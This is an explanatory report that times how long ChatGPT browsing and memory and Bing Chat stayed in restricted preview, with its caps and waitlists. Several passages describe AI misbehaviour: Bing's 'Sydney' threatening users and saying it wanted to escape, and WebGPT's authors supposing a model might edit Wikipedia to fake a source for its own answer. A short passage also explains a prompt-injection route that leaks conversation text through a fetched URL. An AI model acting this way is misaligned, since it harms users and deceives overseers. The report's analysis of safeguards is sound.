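# How long language-model tool features stayed in restricted preview, 2021–2024

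## What counts as a restricted preview, and when does it end?

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. A tool feature lets it do more, such as search the web, run code, call another program or operate a computer. Between 2021 and 2024, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Microsoft (which put a chatbot into its Bing search engine) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) all released such features. Most customers could not use them on the first day. The companies typically began with a waitlist, a usage cap or a label such as "beta", then let more people in over weeks or months, sometimes years.

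Tool features all work in much the same way. Before the conversation starts, the developer gives the model a written description of each tool and how to call it. When a question needs a tool, the model writes a request in the agreed format instead of an answer. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. That software may belong to the developer or to the customer. Anthropic's *Features overview*, a documentation page for programmers, lists web search as running on the platform's machines and computer use (screenshots, mouse clicks, keystrokes) as running on the customer's side.

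Tools add risks that a plain chatbot doesn't have. A wrong answer can lead to a wrong purchase or a deleted file. The model may also mistake text from strangers, such as a sentence on a web page, for an instruction, a problem engineers call prompt injection.

### Why developers release in stages

Staged release is older than tool features. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). OpenAI feared misuse of the larger versions, so it staggered the releases to leave time to analyse the risks and apply what it learned from the smaller ones (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

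The safety argument for a limited release is slightly different when a service runs on the developer's own servers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers, watching for problems, and then widening access. The operator can update or shut down every copy at once, and a flaw that surfaces early hurts fewer people. Cost can also limit access. According to the technology site BGR's *Sam Altman Teases Mysterious But Expensive ChatGPT Features Coming Soon*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X in September 2025 that some coming features would go only to Pro subscribers at first because of what they cost to run.

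Solaiman found no standard time frame for how long a stage should last, noting only that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. There is therefore no external standard for judging whether a ten-week preview is short or long.

The intervals are still of interest because people worried about very capable AI systems had earlier discussed keeping them confined, or "boxed". In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI" that would act on the world only by answering questions. Tool features remove that restriction. The models of 2021 to 2024 were far weaker than the systems in that paper, so the dates cannot settle whether boxing would work, but they do show what developers did when they faced a milder version of the choice of whether to confine a system.

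### What the labels mean

The terms "alpha" and "beta" come from ordinary software development. In an article about an early browsing version of ChatGPT, Search Engine Journal described an alpha as a first version that testers check for bugs, and a beta as a version ready for wide testing by volunteers.

OpenAI described its release stages in May 2023, when it announced that browsing and plugins (connections to other companies' services) were "moving from alpha to beta", according to a post quoted in Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything*. A feature would go first to selected users, then to everyone who signed up for the beta, then to all ChatGPT users, according to Techzine's *Web browsing and plugins now available in beta for ChatGPT Plus*. TestingCatalog's paraphrase in *ChatGPT Alpha* says that only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month,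 can opt in to the beta, and that a feature must meet quality standards before it is released to all users. Neither Techzine nor TestingCatalog mentions a safety test as a condition for moving to the next stage.

With a waitlist, people apply for access and the developer chooses whom to admit. TestingCatalog reported that applicants on OpenAI's plugin form gave their country, named the plugin they wanted most, and said whether they meant to use or build plugins and whether they would send feedback. Microsoft called Bing Chat a "limited preview" when it had a waitlist and an "open preview" when it had none but was still officially unfinished.

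"Research preview" has the least consistent meaning of these terms. OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT, which anyone could sign up for, and said in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) that the purpose was to gather feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic adds the term to "beta" to signal narrower availability or extra constraints.

General availability is the developer's own declaration that a feature has left preview, though a feature may skip stages. Anthropic uses the term to mean that a feature is stable, fully supported and fit for production use. That definition concerns reliability and gives a customer little information about who has access. OpenAI has never reliably used the term to mean that everyone has access. In September 2023, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, image input was to be "generally available to Plus users". In November 2026,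 in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, OpenAI tagged a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet "GA" while it was rolling out gradually to adult Pro subscribers in the United States who held an eligible card.

A restricted preview is any period in which the developer admits only invited or waitlisted users, caps their use, or labels the feature unfinished. These conditions can end on different days, so a single figure for "time in preview" is misleading.

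### Where the clock starts and stops

The clock starts on the day the first outside users get the feature, however few they are. It can stop at four points:

1. Open access for paying users, when every subscriber or every paying developer can use the feature without being selected.
2. Open access for free users, when anyone with an account can.
3. Removal of the beta label, or a declaration of general availability.
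4. Withdrawal, when the developer shuts the feature down or replaces it.

Having to turn a feature on in the settings does not count as selection. In 2023, Plus subscribers had to turn on browsing in a "beta features" panel, but OpenAI did not choose which of them could use it, so access was open even though the feature was still labeled beta.

A preview can reach these end points in any order, and may never reach some of them. Browsing left beta in October 2023, while only paying customers had it. A company can also drop the label without changing anything else. OpenAI removed the word "beta" from its Apps Directory on 18 May 2026 and told business customers that this was only a labelling update.

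The first two end points can fall on different dates in different countries. OpenAI released custom instructions, a setting that stores a user's standing preferences, to Plus subscribers on 20 July 2023 and to free users on 9 August, but withheld it from the European Union and the United Kingdom until 21 August. Free users in the United States therefore had it 12 days before paying subscribers in France. OpenAI still makes such exceptions. When it began offering a redesigned mobile app to some subscribers on 19 November 2026, it left out the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Korea. Each open-access date therefore needs a list of excluded countries.

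### Who may use a feature, and what it can do

This report has so far timed only access limits, which restrict who may use a feature or how much they may use it, and so include usage caps. When GPT-4 reached ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI told Plus subscribers that it would adjust their message cap with demand. Microsoft capped the number of turns in Bing Chat, counting a user's message and the model's reply as one turn.

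Capability limits are restrictions on the feature itself, such as a code sandbox with no internet connection. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, complain that debates about releasing AI confuse how capable a system may become with who may obtain a given capability. Their proposal concerns whole systems and would have regulators administer the tiers, but the distinction applies equally well to a single feature.

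A release on 28 October 2026 had both kinds of restriction. OpenAI began letting people exchange text messages with their "dot", an always-on agent in ChatGPT that carries out tasks between conversations. The feature was in beta and available only to Pro users in the United States, which is an access limit. The dot could text only its owner, which is a capability limit. OpenAI could open the feature to every account holder without changing the capability limit. A developer that widens access quickly has therefore not necessarily stopped being careful, and a long waitlist is poor evidence that a feature is tightly constrained.

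### A worked example: ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts from one conversation into later ones, falls just outside the class of tool features because it stores notes and does not reach the web or anyone's computer. However, Willison (2024), in a blog post also called *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that the model saves a note by sending a message to an internal tool named "bio", and Anthropic lists its own memory feature under tools.

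On 13 February 2024, OpenAI announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was testing memory with "a small portion" of free and Plus users. Metz (2024), reporting for Bloomberg, put the number at hundreds of thousands. On 29 April, all Plus subscribers got memory except those in Europe and Korea. The Decoder (2024) noted that OpenAI gave no reason for the exception. Free users got memory on 5 September. TestingCatalog observed the feature reaching the EU and Korea at about the same time, over roughly two weeks.

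| Where the clock stops | Date | Days after 13 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea | 29 April 2024 | 76 |
| Free users | 5 September 2024 | 205 |
| Plus subscribers in Europe and Korea | about 5 September 2024 | about 205 |
| Removal of the beta label | no such label | none |
| Withdrawal | replacement began 4 June 2026 | 842 |

Memory was in restricted preview for eleven weeks for subscribers in Texas and nearly seven months for subscribers in Germany. The beta label can't be used to date the end of the preview, because OpenAI called the first stage a test and never a beta. Withdrawal is also hard to apply. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT 'Dreaming V3' Memory* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 ChatGPT began switching from the list of saved notes to a background process that compiles memories automatically. Users still had a memory feature, so this is better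 described as a replacement than as a shutdown.

The length of a preview also depends on the start date used. In its post about the new system, OpenAI wrote that memory "first launched in April 2024", which leaves out the February test. Counting from 29 April reduces the wait for most Plus subscribers from 76 days to zero, and the wait for free users from 205 days to 129.

OpenAI also gave little explanation for releasing memory in stages. A stated reason is what the developer said publicly, at the time, about why it was relaxing a limit. Safety evidence is a reported finding about harm or misuse, such as a test result or an incident rate. OpenAI said it ran the test "to learn how useful it is". It added that it was working to reduce biases and to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unasked, which is an assurance that safeguards exist. When it widened access in September, it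 cited user feedback, which had led it to notify people whenever a memory changed. It published no finding about harm at either step.

### How far to trust the dates

Most of the dates come from the developers' own announcements, and developers revise those. In April 2024 OpenAI updated its February post on memory to announce access for Plus subscribers, and BGR quoted the update at the time. A September update in nearly the same words now appears in its place, so anyone relying on the post alone would conclude that Plus subscribers waited 205 days. The ChatGPT release notes have an entry for 29 April but none for the September expansion, so getting the history right requires both pages.

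Release notes also often give only the first day of a rollout. OpenAI allowed a week to bring browsing and plugins to all Plus subscribers in May 2023, a week for its code-running feature that July, and two weeks for a website redesign in November 2024. An interval calculated from these dates can easily be off by a week. An error of that size hardly matters for memory's 76 days, but it could be half the length of a two-week preview.

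Some changes never got a formal notice. Executives announced some of these only in social media posts, which are brief, easy to delete, and often findable now only because a news site copied them. Users noticed others. OpenAI's September 2024 update listed the subscription plans that now had memory but did not mention Europe or Korea, so the date for those places comes from TestingCatalog's observation and is less certain than the other dates in the table.

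## How long did web browsing take, from WebGPT to every ChatGPT user?

OpenAI had a language model that could browse the web fifteen months before any customer could use one. In December 2021 it published WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 text generator that looked things up before answering. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the text-only browser the model used. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and a few other details. It had to reply with one command: search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of earlier steps.

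When the model quoted a passage, the software saved it with the page's title and domain name. Once browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages, and cited them. Citations made the answers easier to grade, because checking whether a quotation supports a claim is much faster than researching the claim from scratch.

GPT-3 could not produce commands in the right format, so people demonstrated them in about 6,000 browsing sessions. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team used most of those comparisons to train a second model to score answers. In the strongest set-up, WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and the scoring model picked one. Evaluators preferred that answer to one written by a human demonstrator 56% of the time.

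Nakano and colleagues also considered the risks of giving a model live access to the web. For example, a model that could fill in web forms might edit a Wikipedia article to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and if it happened to do this during training, the training would probably reinforce it. They rated the risk from WebGPT itself as very low, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and because it was far too weak to get around those limits. They thought the burden of proof for safety should rise as models became more capable, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests designed to catch a model exploiting its access.

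The WebGPT paper also warned that citations could mislead readers by making an answer look authoritative, since the model sometimes relied on poor sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

OpenAI never turned WebGPT into a product that customers could use, so browsing's time in restricted preview does not start in 2021. OpenAI did publish sample answers and the comparison data. In its announcement, it called the system a prototype and said it was working on internal safeguards because the risks of web access would grow with the models.

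### The dispute over WebGPT

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, thought OpenAI should not have built WebGPT at all. The dispute began in the comments on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, Jacob Hilton, who had led the WebGPT project, counted it as alignment research.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, granted that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not dangerous at its level of ability, but he objected to the direction of the work. He argued that training models by trial and error on the live internet rewards them for acting on the world, leaves permanent side effects and makes supervision hard, and that other developers would copy it. His description of WebGPT as reinforcement learning on the internet is only partly accurate. The team trained some models that way, but those in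 its main results learned from demonstrations, and the best of their answers was then selected.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped suggest the project, defended it. He argued that most of the danger comes from making models smarter, so a weaker model with web access is preferable to a smarter one without it. He thought a model capable of doing serious harm through a browser would very likely manage it without one, so relying on the lack of web access would give people a false sense of security. He also said that the WebGPT team had asked him about the risks early on, and that a more convincing case for harm would probably have stopped the work.

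They also disagreed about WebGPT's share of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Christiano said he would think differently if it were more than 0.1%, and Habryka thought 1% a more reasonable starting estimate, but both figures were guesses. Christiano did concede that an impressive demonstration might draw more people and money into the field, which seems the stronger objection with hindsight. OpenAI was not the first to demonstrate such a model, though. Another participant pointed out that Facebook's researchers had published one with search-engine access six months earlier, although it only received documents and could not click through pages.

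Habryka also thought, correctly, that the work was close to commercial use. The following March, OpenAI cited WebGPT as a precedent for the browser it was adding to ChatGPT.

### From 23 March 2023 to 5 February 2025

| Date | Change | Days after first access |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | Alpha for people admitted from a waitlist | 0 |
| 12 May 2023 | Beta for all Plus subscribers, over a week | 50 |
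| 22 June 2023 | Browsing added to the mobile app | 91 |
| 3 July 2023 | Withdrawal | 102 |
| 27 September 2023 | Return for paying customers | 188 |
| 17 October 2023 | Removal of the beta label | 208 |
| 29 May 2024 | Browsing for free users | 433 |
| 31 October 2024 | ChatGPT search, a new version, for Plus and Team subscribers | 588 |
| 16 December 2024 | Search for everyone with an account | 634 |
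| 5 February 2025 | Search without an account | 685 |

OpenAI introduced browsing as one of two plugins it hosted itself. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced that access would begin with a small number of developers and Plus subscribers from a waitlist. OpenAI wanted to "study their real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges", and planned to open plugins to more people "as we learn more". It said red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, had also informed the decision to go slowly. OpenAI was also responding to users, who had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched.

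In March OpenAI gave a reason for the restriction and a condition for relaxing it. Seven weeks later it relaxed the restriction. In its release note of 12 May, OpenAI invited Plus subscribers to "enjoy early access to experimental new features, which may change during development" and told them which settings to change, but it reported nothing from the alpha. OpenAI may have learned a good deal in those seven weeks, but a reader of the note could not tell whether the company had met its own condition or decided that enough time had passed.

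In the June note, which was just as brief, OpenAI told Plus subscribers how to turn on browsing in the mobile app and said it would give them answers that went beyond the model's training data. Subscribers had browsing in the app for eleven days.

### Why OpenAI withdrew browsing, and how it came back

On 3 July OpenAI disabled browsing for everyone. The browser could supply the full text of a page when asked, and some users had discovered that this got them past news sites' paywalls, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw*. The release note said browsing could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want". On its help page OpenAI said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" and "to do right by content owners".

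The head of Bing had explained in a post that Microsoft's Bing Chat already had a mechanism to keep paywalled text out of its answers, provided the publisher had marked the page, and had promised to tell OpenAI to double-check its own product. Search Engine Roundtable's writer noticed the post about a week before *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* appeared.

OpenAI presented the episode as proof that its approach worked. "This is why we started with a beta", it wrote in a post that Digital Trends quoted, adding that it had "learned a lot". That is partly fair, since the company found a fault and switched the feature off for everyone at once. But a staged release is supposed to catch faults while few people have access, and OpenAI withdrew browsing over this fault 52 days after it began opening the feature to every Plus subscriber. Either the alpha testers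 missed the fault or OpenAI did not act on their reports.

The July notice is also the only 2023 release note on browsing in which OpenAI reported a specific finding about misuse. Publishers stood to lose subscription revenue, so the finding is fairly narrow safety evidence. OpenAI used it to close access, and published nothing comparable when it opened browsing in May or dropped the beta label in October.

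Browsing returned on 27 September, after 86 days. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI announced it on LinkedIn and X without a blog post. In the announcement, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols*, OpenAI cited "useful feedback", without saying who gave it, and listed updates that included "following robots.txt and identifying user agents". Robots.txt is a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should not access. A user agent is the name a browser gives when it requests a page, and a publisher who knows the name can block that browser.

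Neither of these was new. In March OpenAI had already written that the browser honoured robots.txt, published the name of its user agent, ChatGPT-User, and warned users that they might see a "click failed" message when a site disallowed the visit. The browser may have stopped following robots.txt by July or never followed it properly, or OpenAI may have been presenting an old safeguard as an improvement. OpenAI did not make clear in the announcement which was true, or whether it had fixed the fault that caused the withdrawal. Robots.txt helps a publisher who wants to keep ChatGPT out entirely, which is a different remedy from stopping the model from reproducing a paywalled article.

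In March 2026, Hilton, who had since left OpenAI, added a note to his LessWrong post warning that the company and its leaders tend to make misleading statements. He was not writing about browsing, and one former employee's opinion does not establish what happened to the robots.txt setting, but it is a reason to check OpenAI's wording against the earlier announcements.

In the September post, OpenAI also dated the "original launch of browsing" to May, leaving out the alpha, much as it later left out the first test of memory. Browsing took 158 days from the May launch to leave beta, compared with 208 from the alpha. Fortune dated the first release to June, but only the mobile version was new then.

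On 17 October, OpenAI announced that browsing, "which we re-launched a few weeks ago, is moving out of beta", and that Plus and Enterprise customers no longer had to switch it on in their settings. It gave no reason and, again, reported no findings. Nobody gained access that day. Browsing had been running for only 122 of the 208 days since the alpha began, including the 20 days since its return, so the 208-day figure overstates how much testing took place.

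### Free users, and a second start with ChatGPT search

In September 2023 OpenAI promised to expand browsing to all users "soon". Free users got it 245 days later, on 29 May 2024, along with other formerly paid tools, according to an OpenAI post quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT free just got a huge upgrade*.

The choice of model probably explains much of that wait. In 2023 subscribers opened browsing from the GPT-4 menu, which free accounts did not have. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* offered free users answers from the web only with the new GPT‑4o model, and limited their use of it. If the model does explain the wait, OpenAI was rationing an expensive model, and browsing had to wait for a cheaper one. The delay would then be weak evidence of how risky the company thought browsing was.

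By then OpenAI was already preparing a replacement. In July 2024 it gave a limited number of users a separate prototype called SearchGPT, Fortune (2024) reported, and on 31 October it built the new search into ChatGPT. Plus and Team subscribers and people on the SearchGPT waitlist could use it that day, according to a notice on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT Search is available for Plus and Team users*. Enterprise and university customers were to get it within weeks, and free users "over the coming months".

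This time OpenAI beat its own estimate. According to later updates to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), everyone with an account could search from 16 December 2024, and people could search without one from 5 February 2025. Both changes applied wherever ChatGPT was available.

OpenAI gave no reason in either update. In the launch post, it said only that ChatGPT could now search "in a much better way than before". AFP, in Fortune's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024), offered a commercial explanation, describing the December opening as a growing threat to Google. That motive is plausible, but OpenAI did not state it.

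Search could count either as a new feature or as an improvement to browsing. In 2023 users had to select browsing from a menu, whereas with the new version ChatGPT could start a search automatically. If the two count as one feature, free users got web access in May 2024, and the December release was only an upgrade.

The gap between paying and free users shrank. Free users got the original browser 383 days after OpenAI began giving it to all Plus subscribers, but they got the new search 46 days after paying users did. A cheaper model, competition with Google, and 18 months of experience with browsing could each explain the difference, but OpenAI did not cite any of these.

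### The browser that could not fill in a form

While OpenAI was changing who could browse, it also limited what the browser could do. In March 2023 it restricted ChatGPT's browser to GET requests, which ask a site for a page. The browser could not send POST requests, which usually submit something to the site, such as a completed form. It could look up a train timetable but not buy the ticket. OpenAI said that "transactional" operations such as submitting forms created more openings for security and safety problems.

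The restriction ruled out the kind of Wikipedia edit that Nakano and colleagues had imagined, but it was looser than WebGPT's. WebGPT could open only search results and the links it found on a page. ChatGPT's browser could evidently open an address that the user supplied, since users could ask it for the full text of a chosen article.

OpenAI acknowledged that limiting the browser to GET requests reduced some risks without eliminating them. One reason is that a web address can carry information. Suppose a page contains a hidden instruction to fetch an attacker's address with part of the user's conversation added to the end. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's server receives that text, even though the browser only requested a page. The limit therefore reduces what an attacker can do through prompt injection but doesn't prevent it.

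OpenAI's later release notes on browsing in 2023 don't mention the limit, so its end has to be dated from another product. It probably ended with Operator, an agent that could click, type and fill in forms in its own browser, which OpenAI released in January 2025 to US subscribers on its most expensive personal plan. If so, the capability limit lasted about 22 months, roughly thirteen times as long as the 50 days OpenAI took to begin opening browsing to every Plus subscriber.

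ChatGPT could already act on the outside world in March 2023, through other companies' plugins. Instacart, OpenTable and Zapier were among the first partners, and OpenAI mentioned booking flights and ordering food as possible uses. These actions went through connections that each company had built and described for the purpose, but OpenAI held back a browser that could submit anything to any site.

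It is also unclear how much of the 22 months was due to caution. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for the limit in March 2023, but that year's models may simply have been too unreliable at using ordinary websites for a form-filling browser to be worth selling.

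## How long was Bing Chat restricted, and how fast were its caps raised?

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chat mode for its search engine, to the public on 7 February 2023, six weeks before OpenAI began testing browsing in ChatGPT. Software sent material from Bing's search results to a language model, which wrote an answer with links to its sources. At launch, Microsoft described the model only as a next-generation OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, and Microsoft confirmed that week that Bing had been using GPT-4 for five weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported.

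### From waitlist to general availability

Bing Chat began as a "limited preview" on desktop computers. Anyone could try sample queries, but people who wanted to ask their own questions had to join a waitlist. More than a million did so in the first 48 hours, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023). On 4 May, 86 days after launch, Microsoft ended the waitlist and began an "open preview" for anyone with a Microsoft account. On 1 December, 297 days after launch, it declared the product, now named Microsoft Copilot, generally available.

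The waitlist had stopped keeping many people out well before May. On 8 March, OnMSFT's *Microsoft pushes Bing Chat's daily turn limit to 120* (2023) noted that Microsoft was approving more applications. Eight days later, Fortune reported that people still had to join the list but faced virtually no wait. If that was true of most applicants, access was open in practice after 37 days, seven weeks before the waitlist ended. Microsoft had planned a quick expansion before it had any results from the preview. On launch day, it said it would admit millions of people in the coming weeks.

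The open preview still required people on desktop computers to use Microsoft's own browser, Edge. Four weeks after the waitlist ended, Microsoft was only considering an experiment with other browsers, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

In its May announcement, Microsoft said that "tremendous customer adoption, engagement and feedback" had made it ready to take the next step. It cited more than half a billion chats in 90 days, over 100 million daily Bing users, and four times as many daily installs of the mobile app as at launch. It also said that real-world testing had been critical to letting more people in, and that Microsoft and OpenAI had continued to add safeguards based on what they saw in the preview. Microsoft did not describe the safeguards or report how often Bing Chat had misbehaved before and after they were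 added. Its list of the problems its teams were working on, from misinformation to data safety, was almost word for word the one it had published in February.

The December announcement was mainly commercial. Microsoft wrote that it wanted to keep up the product's momentum, and mentioned billions of prompts and responses. The announcement gave individuals no new access, but it put the version with data protection for companies under Microsoft's standard licence terms, which included a commitment covering copyright claims. Companies whose rules forbid preview software could also start using it. The 211 days between open preview and general availability are therefore a better measure of how long businesses waited for those terms than of how long anyone waited to use the chatbot.

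### Why Microsoft capped conversations

The preview began with no limit on the length or number of chats (Endicott, 2023, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). Some people talked to the chatbot for two hours at a time. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first seven days, that it had testers in more than 169 countries and that 71% of them had given the answers a thumbs up. But in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its "designed tone".

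Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published a conversation in which Bing Chat called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, according to Fortune (2023). The chatbot also berated other users and threatened some, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again*.

Microsoft offered two explanations. Very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A chat model works from the conversation so far, so each turn adds text that it can mistake for the current request. Similarly, a hostile user could draw a hostile reply, which then became part of the text the model worked from. Microsoft thought the tone problem took a lot of prompting to trigger and that most people would never see it. It was considering a tool for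 restarting a chat and finer control over tone, but did not yet propose a cap.

On 17 February, Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that Microsoft was considering limits. Microsoft imposed them the same day, announcing caps of five turns per session and 50 per day in a post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series.

The session cap dealt directly with the fault by preventing long conversations. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation and start a new topic, which they could do at once, so the cap did little to ration use. It was in effect a capability limit, though Microsoft expressed it as a usage cap. Five turns was also a cautious limit, a third of the length at which the company had reported trouble.

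The daily cap is harder to explain. It would have stopped a person after ten five-turn chats, even though none of them came near the length that confused the model. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but that figure describes the length of single conversations, which the session cap already limited, and is little guide to how many turns a person might want in a day. The daily cap may have helped to control costs or automated use, but Microsoft gave neither as a reason.

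### How fast the caps rose

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Days after the first cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | no cap | no cap | – |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | 4 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | 7 |
| about 4 March | 8 | 100, then 120 by 7 March | about 15 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | 19 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | 24 |
| late March | 20 | 200 | about 42 |
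| 1 June | 30 | 300 | 104 |

The first increase came after four days. The daily cap doubled in a week and the session cap in 19 days, and both had reached six times their original levels after 104 days. Microsoft raised the session cap five times in about six weeks, then kept it unchanged for two months. It ended the waitlist during those two months, so people who joined in May got the same 20-turn sessions as existing users.

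The date of the increase to 20 turns is the least certain. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported on 31 March that users had noticed the increase and that Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, had acknowledged it after a test. Neowin later dated the test to mid-March, so the cap may have quadrupled for some users a week or two earlier than the table shows.

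Microsoft gave its fullest explanation for the smallest increase, to six turns per session and 60 per day. In its 21 February update, *The new Bing and Edge*, the Bing team wrote that many users had asked for longer chats and that it wanted to bring them back "responsibly". According to its data, the new caps would cover the natural daily use of the vast majority. Four days earlier, it had said that the vast majority found their answers within five turns. If both statements were true, the extra turn mostly benefited a minority who wanted to converse. Microsoft knew about these users, and had noted in its first-week review that some people were using the chat for "social entertainment". Usage data can't show whether longer chats are likely to go wrong.

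In the same post, the team said it would next raise the daily cap to 100 turns. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing as Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, announced the increase three days later without giving a further reason (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). Ordinary searches also stopped counting towards the total.

Parakhin said more about what had to happen before sessions could get longer. He wrote that the team was about to release version 96 of its "prompt", presumably the standing instructions the model received before each chat. The new version changed the chatbot's tone and relaxed some constraints, and Parakhin called it a prerequisite for raising the turn limit. This technical condition was more specific than anything in the Bing team's official posts about the caps, but it was not a test result, and he did not say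 how the team would judge whether the new prompt had worked.

The following week, Microsoft repeated that it intended to raise the six-turn limit and added a counter to show when a chat was about to end. It also said it had corrected behaviour that made replies seem defensive or adversarial. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported the next increase, to eight turns. The cap then briefly fell back to six. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reported that Parakhin called this a "regression", an accidental step backwards in the software, and apologised. He said in the same message that the daily limit was now 120 turns.

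On 8 March, Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, announced a cap of ten turns per session. He said engineers were making "steady progress with quality of experience", which gave the company confidence to expand the testing. He did not define quality of experience or give a figure for it, so the phrase could have meant less hostile, faster or more useful replies.

Mehdi's post of 13 March, which OnMSFT (2023) reproduced, raised the cap to 15 turns without giving a reason. The rest of the post was about making replies quicker in one of the chat modes. This increase most needed an explanation, because a month earlier Microsoft had reported trouble in chats of 15 or more questions. The new cap allowed chats of that length again, which the earlier increases to six, eight and ten had not. Jordi Ribas, Bing's head of engineering and product, also gave no reason when he announced the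 30-turn cap on 1 June, which he called "good news".

Microsoft may well have fixed the problem by then. Business Today (2023), summarising a Wall Street Journal report from that June, wrote that users could hold extended conversations without unexpected outbursts only after several months of extensive work. That timeline fits the 30-turn cap better than the 15-turn cap, which came less than five weeks after launch. Microsoft may have tested long chats thoroughly in those weeks, but it did not publish the results.

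By September the caps had largely stopped affecting people. In a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023), Parakhin wrote, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously". He described the limit as mainly a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the subject changed. Microsoft had introduced the session cap because the model became confused, but seven months later it was keeping the cap for these other reasons, not out of continuing caution.

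### The tests in India

All of these intervals start on 7 February 2023, but people outside Microsoft had used a version of the chatbot earlier. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023), the thread described the same kind of rudeness in long exchanges that testers encountered in February. Semafor reported that the chatbot had told one user in India that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another user wrote that Microsoft should fix the bot completely or remove it. A customer service representative on the forum asked whether this was a Bing issue.

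The complaints weaken Microsoft's account of how it discovered the problem. In its 21 February update, the company wrote that it was testing in the open because internal testing would not typically reveal such long and intricate chats. According to Semafor, Parakhin wrote that a year of testing in several countries had produced no such complaints, but later conceded that the team had overlooked some.

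In Microsoft's defence, a few forum posts are easy to overlook, and Gupta had sworn at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, which fits the company's theory that the model copied a user's tone. Semafor's reporter excused the missed posts but argued that executives should have expected trouble anyway. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot from Twitter in less than a day, after it began using racist language. Windows Central was harsher, concluding that the company had been either ignorant of its product's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. The missed complaints also show that testing a product early with outside users reduces risk only if someone reads what they report, which is a general weakness of staged release.

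### Did GPT-4 run in India without clearance?

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to catch problems before users encountered them. According to a Microsoft policy document, the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before it was first released or added to another product. Microsoft said the board's processes dated to 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through a review.

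In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose of the New York Times that the system had failed in India. Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft's 2022 tests used a then-unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. The NZ Herald republished Roose's article.

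Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, telling the Times that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor to the safety board" reviewed and approved it. His mention of a predecessor seems inconsistent with Microsoft's claim that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, although the companies could have set up the processes before they gave the board its final form.

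Microsoft's denial made Kokotajlo's accusation look weak at the time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) called the accusation his only specific complaint in the article and noted the denial.

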